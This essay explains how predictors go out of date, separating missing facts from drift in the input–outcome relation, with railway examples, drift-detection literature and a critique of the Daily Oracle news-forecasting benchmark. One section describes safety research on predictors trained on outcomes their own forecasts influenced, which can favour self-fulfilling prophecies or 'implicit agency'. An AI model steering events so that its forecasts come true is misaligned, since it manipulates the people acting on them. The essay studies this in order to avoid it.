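# Missing facts or changed outcomes: which kind of out-of-date predictor has to be retrained on events it can influence

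## Two ways a predictor goes out of date

A predictor takes inputs, X, and returns a probability or a value for an outcome, Y. Examples include weather models, the software hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and language models when people use them to estimate how likely a government is to fall. Most modern predictors learn a rule from past cases by machine learning. The rule then stays fixed while the world changes, so the forecasts get worse.

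A predictor sometimes gets worse because it lacks a recent fact, and supplying the fact repairs the forecast. At other times it has the facts, but the same facts now lead to different results, and the repair seems to need records of how recent events turned out. People act on forecasts, so a forecast may have altered a result that is later used for training. Some AI safety researchers would rather not train powerful predictors on such results, so it matters whether keeping a predictor up to date requires it.

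### What a predictor learns

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the standard setting with a chemical plant. One training example pairs the sensor readings at 2 p.m. on 2 January (X) with the quality of the product the plant made then (y). The algorithm uses such pairs to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. In use, it has only the readings and must predict the quality.

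Training arrives at that quantity because of the way it scores errors. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, define training as a search for the function with the lowest expected loss, and one common loss is the squared difference between forecast and result. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p and a forecast q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

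No forecast can remove the p(1 − p) part, because the event itself is random. The other part is zero only when q equals p. So, given enough data, training on squared error pushes the forecast towards the true P(Y|X) at the time the data was collected.

On an imaginary railway line, trains run late on 60% of storm days and 10% of other days, and one day in ten is stormy. A predictor trained on several years of records, with the weather among its inputs, learns both rates of lateness.

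### A missing fact

Suppose the weather feed fails. Without it, the best available forecast is the average over stormy and other days, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. If a storm is blowing, this forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.44. Restoring the feed moves the forecast to 60% and lowers the error to 0.24, the lowest possible, without any retraining or data on recent delays. A predictor has stale knowledge when it lacks recent facts but its learned relation between inputs and outcomes still holds.

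Language models, which learn by predicting the next words of a very large body of text, are the familiar case. Their training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's stored fact as out of date when the right answer to a question has changed since the cutoff. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tuchel as the coach of the Paris football club PSG in 2026. Tuchel was an earlier coach, and the right answer was Luis Enrique. An outdated answer differs from an invented one, such as the coach the same model named for the club NK Lokomotiva, who appears nowhere in the club's record.

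A model's own confidence hardly indicates which of its facts are outdated. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 3,511 questions about who heads, coaches, chairs or owns something. Methods that look for uncertainty or falsehood scored only 0.49 to 0.57 at separating outdated facts from current ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that they trained on the models' internal activations to make this distinction scored 0.83 to 0.95.

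They call the condition "temporal drift", which is misleading because the relation between evidence and answer has not changed. A 2026 news page that names Luis Enrique as coach supports the answer "Luis Enrique" just as a 2019 page supported "Tuchel". If the bare question is the whole input, however, the right output for that input has changed, so the line between a missing fact and a changed relation depends on what counts as input. The useful test is whether more input, such as a document, would let the old relation produce the right answer.

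*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is outdated when somebody asks about it, given that it was true at the training cutoff. This probability rises with the time since the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines declined roughly linearly with the year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions that also reviews earlier medical tests, gives a likely reason, which is that the training text contains a lot of older literature and little about newer verdicts, even those from before the cutoff.

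### A changed relation

In the railway example, engineers rebuild the drainage so that storms no longer flood the track, and trains now run late on only 20% of storm days. The weather feed still works, so the predictor receives the storm data, but it still forecasts a 60% chance of delay when a storm arrives.

With a true probability of p = 0.2 and a forecast of q = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, twice the minimum of 0.16. A predictor that has no weather feed and always forecasts 15% would have an error of about 0.16 on these days, so the fresh and accurate fact now makes the forecast worse. This is mapping drift: a change over time in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the same inputs.

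Gama and colleagues illustrate changed outcomes with a reader of property news. While she looks for a flat, articles about dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles about holiday homes are not. After she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the reverse is true, although the incoming articles may not have changed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give the example of a tax law that changes which taxpayers count as compliant. They also point out that such a change may affect only some inputs, as when a new form of fraud appears and the older forms continue.

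The railway's change is of that partial kind, and it is easy to miss because nine days in ten are unchanged. The predictor's average squared error over all days rises from 0.105 before the rebuilding to 0.113 after it, and a manager watching that average could mistake the increase for noise.

### Changes in how common things are

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a rough winter on the old line brings storms on 30% of days instead of 10%. Trains run late on 25% of all days instead of 15%, but a predictor with a weather feed needs no correction, because trains still run late on 60% of storm days and 10% of other days. At most, its estimate for storm days may be imprecise because it trained on few of them. Lemberger and Panico describe the standard remedy, which is to weight each old case by how common its inputs are now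 relative to training. Here each storm day would count three times and each other day about 0.78 times. Calculating the weights requires only the inputs, not new outcomes, but the method fails for inputs that never occurred in training.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome, while P(X|Y) stays the same. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call it prior probability shift and restrict the term to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have a fever and 20% of people without it do. When 10% of patients have influenza, the probability that a patient with a fever has it is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with influenza to 30%, that probability rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63%.

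So P(Y|X) has moved, and by the definition above this is mapping drift too, though it is unusually easy to correct. The share of feverish patients rises from 26% to 38%, and since the fever rates with and without influenza are fixed, a doctor can calculate the new prevalence, 30%, from the 38% without testing anybody. Lemberger and Panico report an iterative version of this calculation on three medical data sets. The experimenters trained classifiers on equal numbers of each class and tested them on data with a 20/80 split. On the diabetes data the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, against 78% for a classifier supplied with the true proportions. On the breast cancer data there was little to gain (91.3% to 92.0%).

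All this assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed. Without this or a similar restriction, different joint distributions can fit the observed inputs equally well (Tasche, 2023).

### Narrow and broad "concept drift"

Many authors use "concept drift" to mean mapping drift, but many others use it for any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which includes covariate shift and label shift. Gama and colleagues use this broad sense and call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift", with a footnote explaining that the other types are drift too. Webb and colleagues also equate a concept with the joint distribution. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, adopt the broad sense partly because a growing number of publications already used it, and *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) does the same. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning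 based hashing schemes* (2025) still uses the narrow sense, formally defining concept drift as a change in the probability of a class given the input.

Writers also disagree about whether predictable changes count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable changes, so it treats summer heat and winter cold as part of the concept, whereas Webb and colleagues use the four seasons as their example of cyclical drift. Lemberger and Panico note that some writers use "real concept drift" for covariate shift, which is close to the opposite of what Gama and colleagues mean by it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list about a page of such conflicts and call the inconsistent terminology "a disservice to the field".

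The statement "concept drift requires new labels" is false if "concept drift" is used in the broad sense, because a stormier winter is then concept drift and requires no new labels. It is plausible only for mapping drift, and even there it needs a qualification, as the influenza case shows.

### Outcomes as training data, and outcomes the forecast can change

An outcome label is the recorded result of an event, paired with the inputs used to predict it. On the railway, one label is "late" or "on time" for a given day, paired with that day's weather. Gama and colleagues describe the usual routine for keeping a predictor current as a loop in which the predictor makes a forecast, the true label arrives later and shows the size of the error, and the learning algorithm updates the model with the new pair. The remedies Lemberger and Panico list for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes,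 such as retraining on a sliding window of fresh data or giving old cases less weight, also require fresh labels.

The right labels can take a long time to collect. If one day in ten is stormy, the railway needs about a hundred days to get ten storm-day labels. If trains ran late on two of those ten days, that would be decent evidence of a change, since at the old 60% rate there would be two or fewer late days only about one time in eighty. But the new rate would still be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

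The labels may also reflect the effects of the forecast itself. An influenceable outcome is one that the predictor's published output can change. Suppose that, before the drainage work, the railway's operator sees a morning forecast of 60% and puts on extra staff, and trains then run late on only 30% of storm days. Retraining on the records from those days lowers the forecast to 30%, so the operator sends the extra staff home and trains go back to running late on 60% of storm days. The records also no longer show why delays changed. A drop in storm-day delays might come from new drains or from the operator's response to the forecast, and only the drains would justify lowering the forecast for an operator who has not yet acted.

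A forecast can also influence events in a way that confirms it. In an experiment in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), investors and customers react to a published profit forecast, and the company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without the forecast plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8. Retraining on that result and publishing 7.8 raises the profit to 8.88, and the next round raises it to 9.53. The sequence settles at 10.5, where forecast and result agree exactly. The final forecast has no error, but it is 75% above what the company would have earned without a published forecast. Ordinary retraining on the latest figure produces this result, and no step involves a goal.

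Safety researchers worry that training a capable system could do more than drift into such a point. If the training signal depends on how events turn out after people read the system's forecasts, a forecast that brings about its own success scores at least as well as one that was simply right, and training can favour whatever internal processes produce such forecasts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the example of an AI whose stock-price forecasts lead people to buy or sell, which helps decide whether the forecasts come true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the danger implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers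 never specified. They propose consequence-invariant training, in which the downstream effects of a predictor's outputs never enter the training signal or the choice of its successor. Such a predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but nothing in training rewards it for bringing them about. The proposal is a formal argument with several parts specified only as requirements, so nobody can yet point to a finished system that meets it. The predictor also learns from a fixed dataset, which goes out of date.

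### The claim in four links

The fear is that consequence-invariant training will become impractical because the mapping drifts, the predictor has to learn the new mapping, and the only data for learning it are outcomes the predictor has already influenced. This argument has four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. The drift needs outcome labels. On the railway this fails if the engineers' report on the new drains, together with experience from other lines, is enough to work out that storms now delay trains on about 20% of days.
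2. The labels must date from after deployment. This fails if the engineers finished the drains before the predictor went into service, because the delays recorded in between already show the new rate and no published forecast had touched them.
3. The labels must be ones that the predictor influenced. This fails if the operator cannot act on the forecast, or if the railway keeps the forecast from the operator on some days and learns from those days only.
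4. The labels must enter the predictor's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as a training signal. This fails if the railway instead feeds in a running count of recent storm-day delays as one more input, and the predictor, having learned earlier how to use such counts, lowers its forecast with its weights untouched.

If any link fails, the company does not have to train on outcomes it has influenced. It may still do so because they are plentiful and cheap, but that isn't evidence that it had to. Whether it has to also depends on how accurate the predictor must be. The railway could leave its predictor unchanged and accept 0.16 of avoidable squared error on every storm day, which may be a sensible choice for a commuter line.

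## When text can reveal a change and when only outcomes can

The first step in that argument was that handling mapping drift requires outcome labels. This is provably true for a learner that gets new inputs but has no other information about the change. Most learners have some other information, and whether they still need outcome labels depends on what it is.

### Two railways with the same weather

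Suppose there are two copies of the railway, and both have storms on one day in ten. The first still has its old drains, and its trains run late on 60% of storm days. Engineers have rebuilt the drains on the second, and its trains run late on 20% of storm days. An analyst has to update the predictor for one of them without knowing which, and she has only the recent weather feed.

The two feeds follow the same distribution, so any procedure she applies to the feed gives the same storm-day forecast, q, for both railways. Her avoidable squared error is (q − 0.6)² on the old railway and (q − 0.2)² on the rebuilt one. If she keeps forecasting 60%, that error is 0 on the old railway and 0.16 on the rebuilt one. If she forecasts 40%, it is 0.04 on both. No value of q is right for both railways, and a century of weather data would not help, because it would also look the same for both.

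She can't even find out that something has changed. If an alarm that reads the weather feed goes off with probability 30% on the rebuilt railway, it also goes off with probability 30% on the old one, where it is a false alarm. More generally, Le Cam's bound states that the false-alarm rate plus the rate of missed changes is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here the distance is zero, so the two rates add up to at least 1, and no alarm can do better than a coin toss. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares. When only P(Y|X) changes, no combination of the models' input-based estimates of their own error detects the change better than chance.

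*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a matching experiment that changed P(Y|X) but not the inputs. None of its monitoring metrics changed at all, in any time window or in either test domain. The metrics are functions of the inputs, so this result was nearly certain.

Webb and colleagues give the everyday example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and then cuts one product's rate to 5%. If product type is the only input, the distribution of inputs stays the same.

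### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves results that fit this argument, although for a slightly different problem. A learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution (the past, say) and unlabelled examples from a target distribution (the present). It must produce a yes-or-no rule that does nearly as well on the target as the best rule in some fixed class.

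In one construction, the examples can be pictured as marks on a finely divided ruler. Past examples are all on odd-numbered marks and have the label 0. Present examples are all on even-numbered marks, which either all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. The learner sees the same examples in both cases, so it cannot tell which labelling is correct. Whatever rule it produces, its error rates under the two labellings add up to exactly 1. So for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling under which the learner's error rate is 50% or more at least half the time.

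P(Y|X) never changes in this construction. The past contained no even marks, so this is covariate shift. The theorems are therefore more discouraging than the story of the two railways, because they show that unlabelled data can be insufficient even when the mapping does not change. According to Ben-David and colleagues, learning succeeds if two conditions both hold: the past and present inputs look alike to the rules in the class, and some single rule in the class does well on both past and present. Neither condition is enough without the other, even when P(Y|X) is unchanged. The second condition also assumes that there is no large mapping drift, since no rule can do well both before and after a change that reverses many of the answers.

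Their result also bears on reweighting old cases under covariate shift. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1. In the past, those between 0.7 and 0.9 had the label 0 and all others had the label 1. The present inputs all lie above 0.9, and the rule must have the form "1 below some cut, 0 above it". Ordinary training puts the cut at 0.7, so it gives every present input a 0. Weighting moves the cut to the top of the range, so every present input gets a 1. If the labels above 0.9 are still 1, weighting makes every present prediction right instead of wrong. If those labels have flipped to 0, it does the reverse, and the unlabelled data is the same in both cases.

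These are worst-case results, and the ruler example is an unusual case. Someone with good reason to think that labels don't flip between neighbouring points can rule it out, and the proof then no longer applies. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) explains that no guarantee is possible without assumptions, but well-chosen ones can provide it. Those assumptions may have to be very strong. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

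### What drift detectors can find

Labels cost money, so there is a market for software that detects drift without them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that without labels one can detect a change in the inputs, or in both the inputs and the mapping from inputs to labels, but not in the mapping alone. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) complain in *Time to Retrain?* that many methods presented as concept drift detection monitor only the inputs, assuming that the inputs and the mapping change together.

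That assumption can also fail in the other direction. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that studies fish behaviour and uses water temperature as an input. A steady rise in temperature will set off any input monitor, even if the rise is too small to affect the fish.

Detecting a change can take only a few labels. CDSeer, a tool built by Pham and colleagues, runs a second model beside the deployed one. It groups recent inputs into clusters, asks experts to label a small sample from them (at most about 1% of the recent data), spreads those labels to similar inputs and retrains the second model on the result. It raises an alarm when the two models start to disagree more often. On a data set from the telecoms company Ericsson, where some of the tool's developers work, CDSeer had 57.1%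 better precision than the leading comparable method and used 99% fewer labels. But to repair the deployed model after an alarm, the procedure retrains it on data with true labels.

The predictor's error depends on outcomes, but by itself it is a poor guide to mapping drift. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites a 2023 proof by Hinder and co-authors that no detector based only on a model's loss works in all cases. On the railway, a winter with storms on 30% of days raises the predictor's average squared error by 0.03 without any drift, because storm days are harder to predict. That is nearly four times the rise that the new drains caused. If trains began to run late on 90% of storm days, the error on those days would fall from 0.24 to 0.18, even though the 60% forecast would now be 30 percentage points too low. To find mapping drift, the analyst has to compare outcomes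 with forecasts separately for storm days.

She also has to wait for those outcomes. In a test in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that found a changed mapping after 1,300 samples needed 2,300 when the labels came 1,000 samples late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. The delay did not affect how fast it found changes in the inputs. Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, therefore use input changes as an early warning. They combine six signals, four of which need no labels. Only the other two, a delayed error rate and a measure based on the model's gradients, can react when the mapping alone has changed.

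### Working out a new base rate

Label shift is the clearest exception. Suppose the railway uses a classifier to identify late trains from passengers' posts. It flags 80% of late trains and 10% of punctual ones. In an ordinary month 15% of trains are late, so it flags 0.8 × 15% + 0.1 × 85% = 20.5% of all trains. This month it flags 38%, and the official punctuality records will not arrive for weeks.

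If passengers write about late and punctual trains just as they did before, the share of late trains, π, has to satisfy

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.38,

which gives π = 0.28/0.7 = 40%. In general, one subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of cases flagged, and divides by the gap between the hit rate and the false-flag rate. The forecasts for individual trains can then follow, as the forecasts for feverish patients did: the probability of lateness rises from 59% to 84% for a flagged train and from 4% to 13% for an unflagged one. Nobody has looked up whether a single train was late this month.

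Because of the division, weak classifiers are nearly useless for this. With 1,000 trains, the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, but the standard error would be about 15 points if the classifier flagged 45% of late trains and 35% of punctual ones.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two flag rates have not changed. Suppose that lateness stayed at 15% but the railway launched an app that invites passengers to comment on every journey, so that the classifier now flags 30% of punctual trains. It would then flag 0.8 × 15% + 0.3 × 85%, again about 38% of all trains. Because a crisis and a new app produce the same number, telling them apart requires either some outcomes or knowing about the app. Das, Lade and Srinivasan (2020), in *Model adaptation and unsupervised learning with non-stationary batch data*, reject the label-shift assumption as too restrictive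 for a similar reason. They argue that in most practical applications P(X|Y) also drifts gradually.

### Drift that moves the inputs as it goes

Das and colleagues instead assume that the inputs change whenever the mapping does, and that both change smoothly. For example, a vibration sensor on the railway's trains might read around 20 on a train that is about to break down and around 10 on a sound one, so the predictor flags any train that reads above 15. As the sensor ages, its readings rise by 1 every month. After six months a sound train reads 16, and the predictor flags every train. This is mapping drift, because a reading of 16 used to indicate a coming breakdown and now indicates a sound train.

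A learner can follow the change without records of breakdowns if it updates every month. After one month, the two groups' readings have risen from 10 and 20 to 11 and 21. The learner assigns each train to whichever of last month's averages is nearer, then recomputes the averages. A learner that updates only once, after six months, puts all the sound trains in the breakdown group, because their reading of 16 is nearer to 20 than to 10.

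The algorithm of Das and colleagues does something similar with probabilities. It labels each new input with the class to which the old model gives the higher probability, re-estimates the class probabilities from those labels, and adjusts the current probabilities toward the new estimates until the gap between them is small. On artificial data and on manufacturing data, it did better than an unchanged model and worse than a model trained on new labels. Das and colleagues claim that the procedure converges to the true probabilities, but that seems too strong. It compares the model's labels only with the model's own probabilities, not with outcomes, so it can converge to probabilities that match the labels but are wrong. The main restriction, which they acknowledge, is that the method does not cover drift in P(Y|X) when the inputs are unchanged.

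A change in the inputs doesn't determine what happened to the mapping from inputs to outcomes. Readings that rise by 1 a month might come from an ageing sensor or from a fleet that is wearing out under a good sensor. If the fleet is wearing out, the line should stay at 15. The readings are the same in both cases, so only somebody who knows the sensor can tell which it is, and often there is such a person. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner whose images look different from the old ones. The hospital knows that it changed the scanner and not the patients, so it has good reason to match new images to old ones and keep the old diagnoses.

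These methods help less with forecasting than with diagnosis. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) explains that a change in the mechanism that produces an outcome reaches the inputs only if some of them are effects of that outcome. Passengers' posts, for example, are effects of a late train. A forecast's inputs come before the event, so they can't be its effects. They may share a cause with it, though, and yesterday's outcome is often one of today's inputs.

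### Hidden context

Now suppose the railway has many lines, and engineers rebuild the drains on one line after another. Trains run late on 60% of storm days on lines with old drains and on 20% on rebuilt lines, and these rates stay fixed. A predictor whose only input is the weather has to forecast the average over all the lines, which falls as more are rebuilt. The average is 50% with a quarter of the lines rebuilt, and 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% with three quarters rebuilt.

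Written out for any context C, the relation is

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X), summed over the values c that the context can take.

The left side can drift when the mix of contexts changes, even if every P(Y|X, C) on the right stays constant. Drainage here is a hidden context, meaning a condition that affects the outcome but is not among the predictor's inputs. Widmer and Kubat worked on hidden contexts in 1996, in the paper that Souza and colleagues cite for the term "concept drift".

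A predictor that takes each line's drainage as an input, and was trained on lines with both kinds of drainage, needs an up-to-date list of rebuilt lines as the work goes on, but no new labels. When three quarters of the lines have been rebuilt, the expected squared errors on storm days are as follows.

| Predictor | Storm-day forecast | Expected squared error | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only, never updated | 60% everywhere | 0.30 | none |
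| Weather only, retrained on recent storm days | 30% everywhere | 0.21 | many |
| Weather and drainage | 60% on old lines, 20% on rebuilt ones | 0.18 | none |

So the list of finished lines is more useful than retraining and takes fewer resources. The retrained predictor is right on average, but its predictions are too optimistic for the old lines and too pessimistic for the rebuilt ones. It will also be out of date again when the engineers finish the next line.

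The same engineering work counts as mapping drift for the weather-only predictor and as a missing fact for the one with the list. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) presents a method that uses this dependence on the choice of inputs. The user names a context variable, such as the time, the lighting or the weather, and the detector flags only changes that a different mix of contexts would not explain. With drainage as the context, the detector would not flag the building programme itself, but it would flag an increase in how often trains on rebuilt lines run late. Detecting that increase would require labels, which, according to the paper, are rarely available after deployment. The seasonal changes that *Learning from Data Streams* excludes from drift fit the same pattern, with the calendar as the context.

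### Where adding context stops working

All mapping drift is missing context in a trivial sense, because one can always define C as "whatever has changed". If the new drains silt up and the figure for rebuilt lines gradually rises from 20% to 35%, silt can be counted as context too. But defining C this way helps the predictor only if it can find out how much silt there is and has already learned what effect silt has.

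Sometimes nobody recorded the context, but other inputs may reveal it. Suppose the railway lost the paperwork and knows only that three quarters of the lines have new drains, not which ones. Flood sensors that stay dry in a storm would suggest new drains. In a similar example from Souza and colleagues, unrelated people wear motion sensors. If one of them is eating, it is probably lunchtime, so the others are more likely to be eating too.

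Failing that, the railway needs outcomes, though perhaps very few. Trains are eight times as likely to run on time through three storm days with new drains (0.8³ = 0.51) as with old ones (0.4³ = 0.064). If the odds that a line has new drains were 3 to 1 beforehand, three on-time storm days raise them to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. Three results are enough because the predictor already has the two possible rates and only needs to identify which one applies. It can also take the results as inputs, without any change to its weights.

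A change is harder to predict when its context has no precedent in the training data. Adding drainage to the inputs turns mapping drift into covariate shift, since the mix of lines changes and P(late | storm, drainage) does not. The theorems of Ben-David and colleagues apply to that situation. If no line in the training data has a new type of drain, past delays can't determine whether trains on a line with that drain will be late in a storm. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* gives an economic example, in which a policy change makes a tax affect demand directly for the first time. Records from before the change can't show how strong the new effect is.

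An engineer would still make a decent estimate for the new drains from how fast they carry off water, or from a foreign railway that already has them. A language model that has read enough about drains might do the same. These estimates assume that the foreign line resembles this one. That assumption is reasonable, but no one can check it with weather data.

Some predictors have the fact but not its effect. A model may have read that the operator rebuilt the drains but have no idea how much difference drains make. Even a rough guess can help a lot. If the model lowers its forecast of late trains on storm days from 60% to 40% and the truth is 20%, its avoidable error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, so half the needed correction removes three quarters of the avoidable error. But the guess can also make the forecast worse. Suppose the building work has left speed restrictions in place and trains now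 run late on 75% of storm days. A model that stayed at 60% would have an avoidable error of about 0.02, compared with about 0.12 for one that moved to 40%. The announcement alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but outcomes from a few storm days would, and text about the speed restrictions might.

### Text that reports outcomes

So far, documents have supplied context, such as which lines have new drains or that a sensor is old, but they can also supply outcomes. Suppose someone asks on Monday evening whether the 8:14 train will be late on Tuesday, with a storm on the way. On Wednesday the local paper reports that the 8:14 arrived forty minutes late in the storm. Anyone who kept Monday's inputs can use that report as their outcome label.

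A language model can learn from outcomes without a table that pairs questions with answers. The newspaper's sentence mentions both the storm and the delay, so a model trained to predict each next word in it is learning how often delays go with storms. A developer who updates a model only on fresh text is therefore still training it on outcomes to some extent. If the operator acted on a published forecast on Tuesday, the newspaper's sentence also reflects the effect of that forecast.

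News reports make skewed labels because newspapers are more likely to report problems. Suppose a paper covers 90% of storm days with delays and 20% of storm days without them, and the true rate of delay is now 20%. Delays then make up 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or 53%, of the storm days it covers. A model that took its rates from the paper would lower its forecast only from 60% to 53%, although the new drains had cut delays by two thirds. The paper's two coverage rates could be used to correct this, with the same arithmetic as for the passengers' posts, but usually nobody knows them.

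Official statistics are far better. If the railway's annual report states that trains on rebuilt lines ran late on 20% of storm days, that sentence can replace many labels, since estimating a 20% rate with a standard error of 2 points takes 400 storm-day results. Somebody still had to record those results, so the sentence is no exception to the impossibility argument. The report also comes later than the engineers' bulletin about the new drains, which can reach the predictor before the first storm, because the railway can't report a rate until there have been enough storms to estimate it.

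## News questions asked after a language model's training data ends

Daily news is convenient for measuring how a language model's accuracy changes after its training data ends, because the model can't have seen later events in training. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about future events, generated from news articles. They tested eight models and found that accuracy declined as the news became more recent, from 2020 to 2024. For most of the models, it declined even when the prompt contained the article with the answer. They concluded that language models need continued pretraining, which is further next-word training on newer text.

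If they are right, new text repairs the loss without anyone having to collect outcome labels. But the decline they measured has several causes, some of them unrelated to staleness.

### How Daily Oracle makes its questions

For each day, a program picks six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. A language model writes two true/false questions and two four-option multiple-choice questions from each article. A cheaper model then scores each question on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have known the answer before the article came out. The program keeps questions that score at least 13 out of 14 points. The version that Dai and colleagues analysed has 31,510 questions, of which 16,783 are true/false and 14,727 are multiple-choice.

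One question asks which streaming service will have *The First Omen* by May 2024 (the answer is Hulu). The publication date of the news article behind the question counts as the date of the event. A model whose training data ends before that date has to forecast the answer, while a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on it. But another question asks how many US states the total eclipse of April 2024 will cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. Four people checked whether the answers to 60 of the questions were unknowable in advance. Their agreement was barely better than chance, although the agreement statistic also comes out low when nearly every question passes.

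### Accuracy without any articles

When the models had to answer from memory, their average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, a relative drop of 21.55%. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a relative drop of 11.33%. Guessing gives 50% on true/false questions and 25% on multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4's training data ends in April 2023. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.23% a year before that cutoff and 18.54% a year after it. Its true/false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff (5.83% a year) than after it (1.96% a year). Five of the eight models have a known cutoff, which gives ten comparisons across the two question types, and accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of them. GPT-4's multiple-choice result is the largest of those changes and is not typical of the rest.

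Refusals make the decline in true/false accuracy look larger than it is. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B often replied that they could not predict the future, even though the prompt told them to answer, and Dai and colleagues counted these replies as errors. The two models refused roughly 10% to 30% of true/false questions. A model that refuses a quarter of the questions and guesses the rest at random would score about 37.5%, and Mixtral's average for 2024 was 36%. Between 2020 and 2024, average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 38.5% for these two models and from 66.7% to 57.2% for the other six. Dai and colleagues still found a decline when they left refusals out of the calculation.

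The questions themselves also changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced them until September 2024, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o took over in October. If the new questions were harder or easier, the end point of every comparison would move. However, more than three quarters of the decline came earlier:

| Average of the eight models | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 64.4% | 55.2% | 52.5% |
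| Multiple choice | 57.6% | 50.2% | 48.2% |

The final multiple-choice figure of 51.69% is higher than the 2024 average, so the last questions may even have been easier. With about 245 multiple-choice questions a month, the difference could also be chance.

### Memory that looks like forecasting

A more basic problem with comparing scores before and after a cutoff is that they measure different abilities. Suppose a model has memorized the outcome of 40% of the events before its cutoff and forecasts the others with 55% accuracy. On true/false questions it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 73%. After the cutoff it has memorized no outcomes and scores 55%. Its score has dropped by 18 points, although it forecasts as well as before. Training on text from the missing period would raise its score on events from that period, because the model would learn what happened, but it would still score 55% on events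 after the new cutoff.

Dai and colleagues found that, as with the medical guidelines and legal verdicts, accuracy fell in the months before the cutoff. They too attribute this to the small amount of recent material in the training data. They also found that multiple-choice accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, even those with much later cutoffs. They guess that the usual training datasets contain more text from before that date, or that fewer websites allowed crawlers afterwards.

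The model has no memory of outcomes after its cutoff, so its performance most likely keeps declining there because it lacks more and more of the background. For example, one question is whether a committee of the US House of Representatives will vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. A model whose data ends in 2021 was trained on less text about the long dispute over the app than one whose data ends in 2023. The problem is stale knowledge, so more documents should help.

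### Adding retrieved articles

Dai and colleagues tested this by giving the models news articles along with each question. A keyword search picked the five best matches published before the day of the event, each cut to 512 words. In some runs the search also excluded articles published after a fixed date, such as September 2023, to imitate an archive that was no longer updated.

Mixtral's accuracy rose when the articles were published closer to the event. Llama-3-8B did better with articles from after its March 2023 cutoff, but older articles sometimes made it less accurate than having none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model without articles and did worse with them, perhaps because irrelevant articles misled it. Accuracy still declined over time, whatever cutoff date the search used.

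That remaining decline is weak evidence of mapping drift, because five shortened articles leave out much of what a forecaster would want to know. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found a similar shortfall on questions from forecasting tournaments. Retrieved news raised a model's true/false accuracy from 60.0% to 65.4%, while the human participants' combined forecast was right 92.4% of the time. Either the search missed what the participants knew, or the model could not use it.

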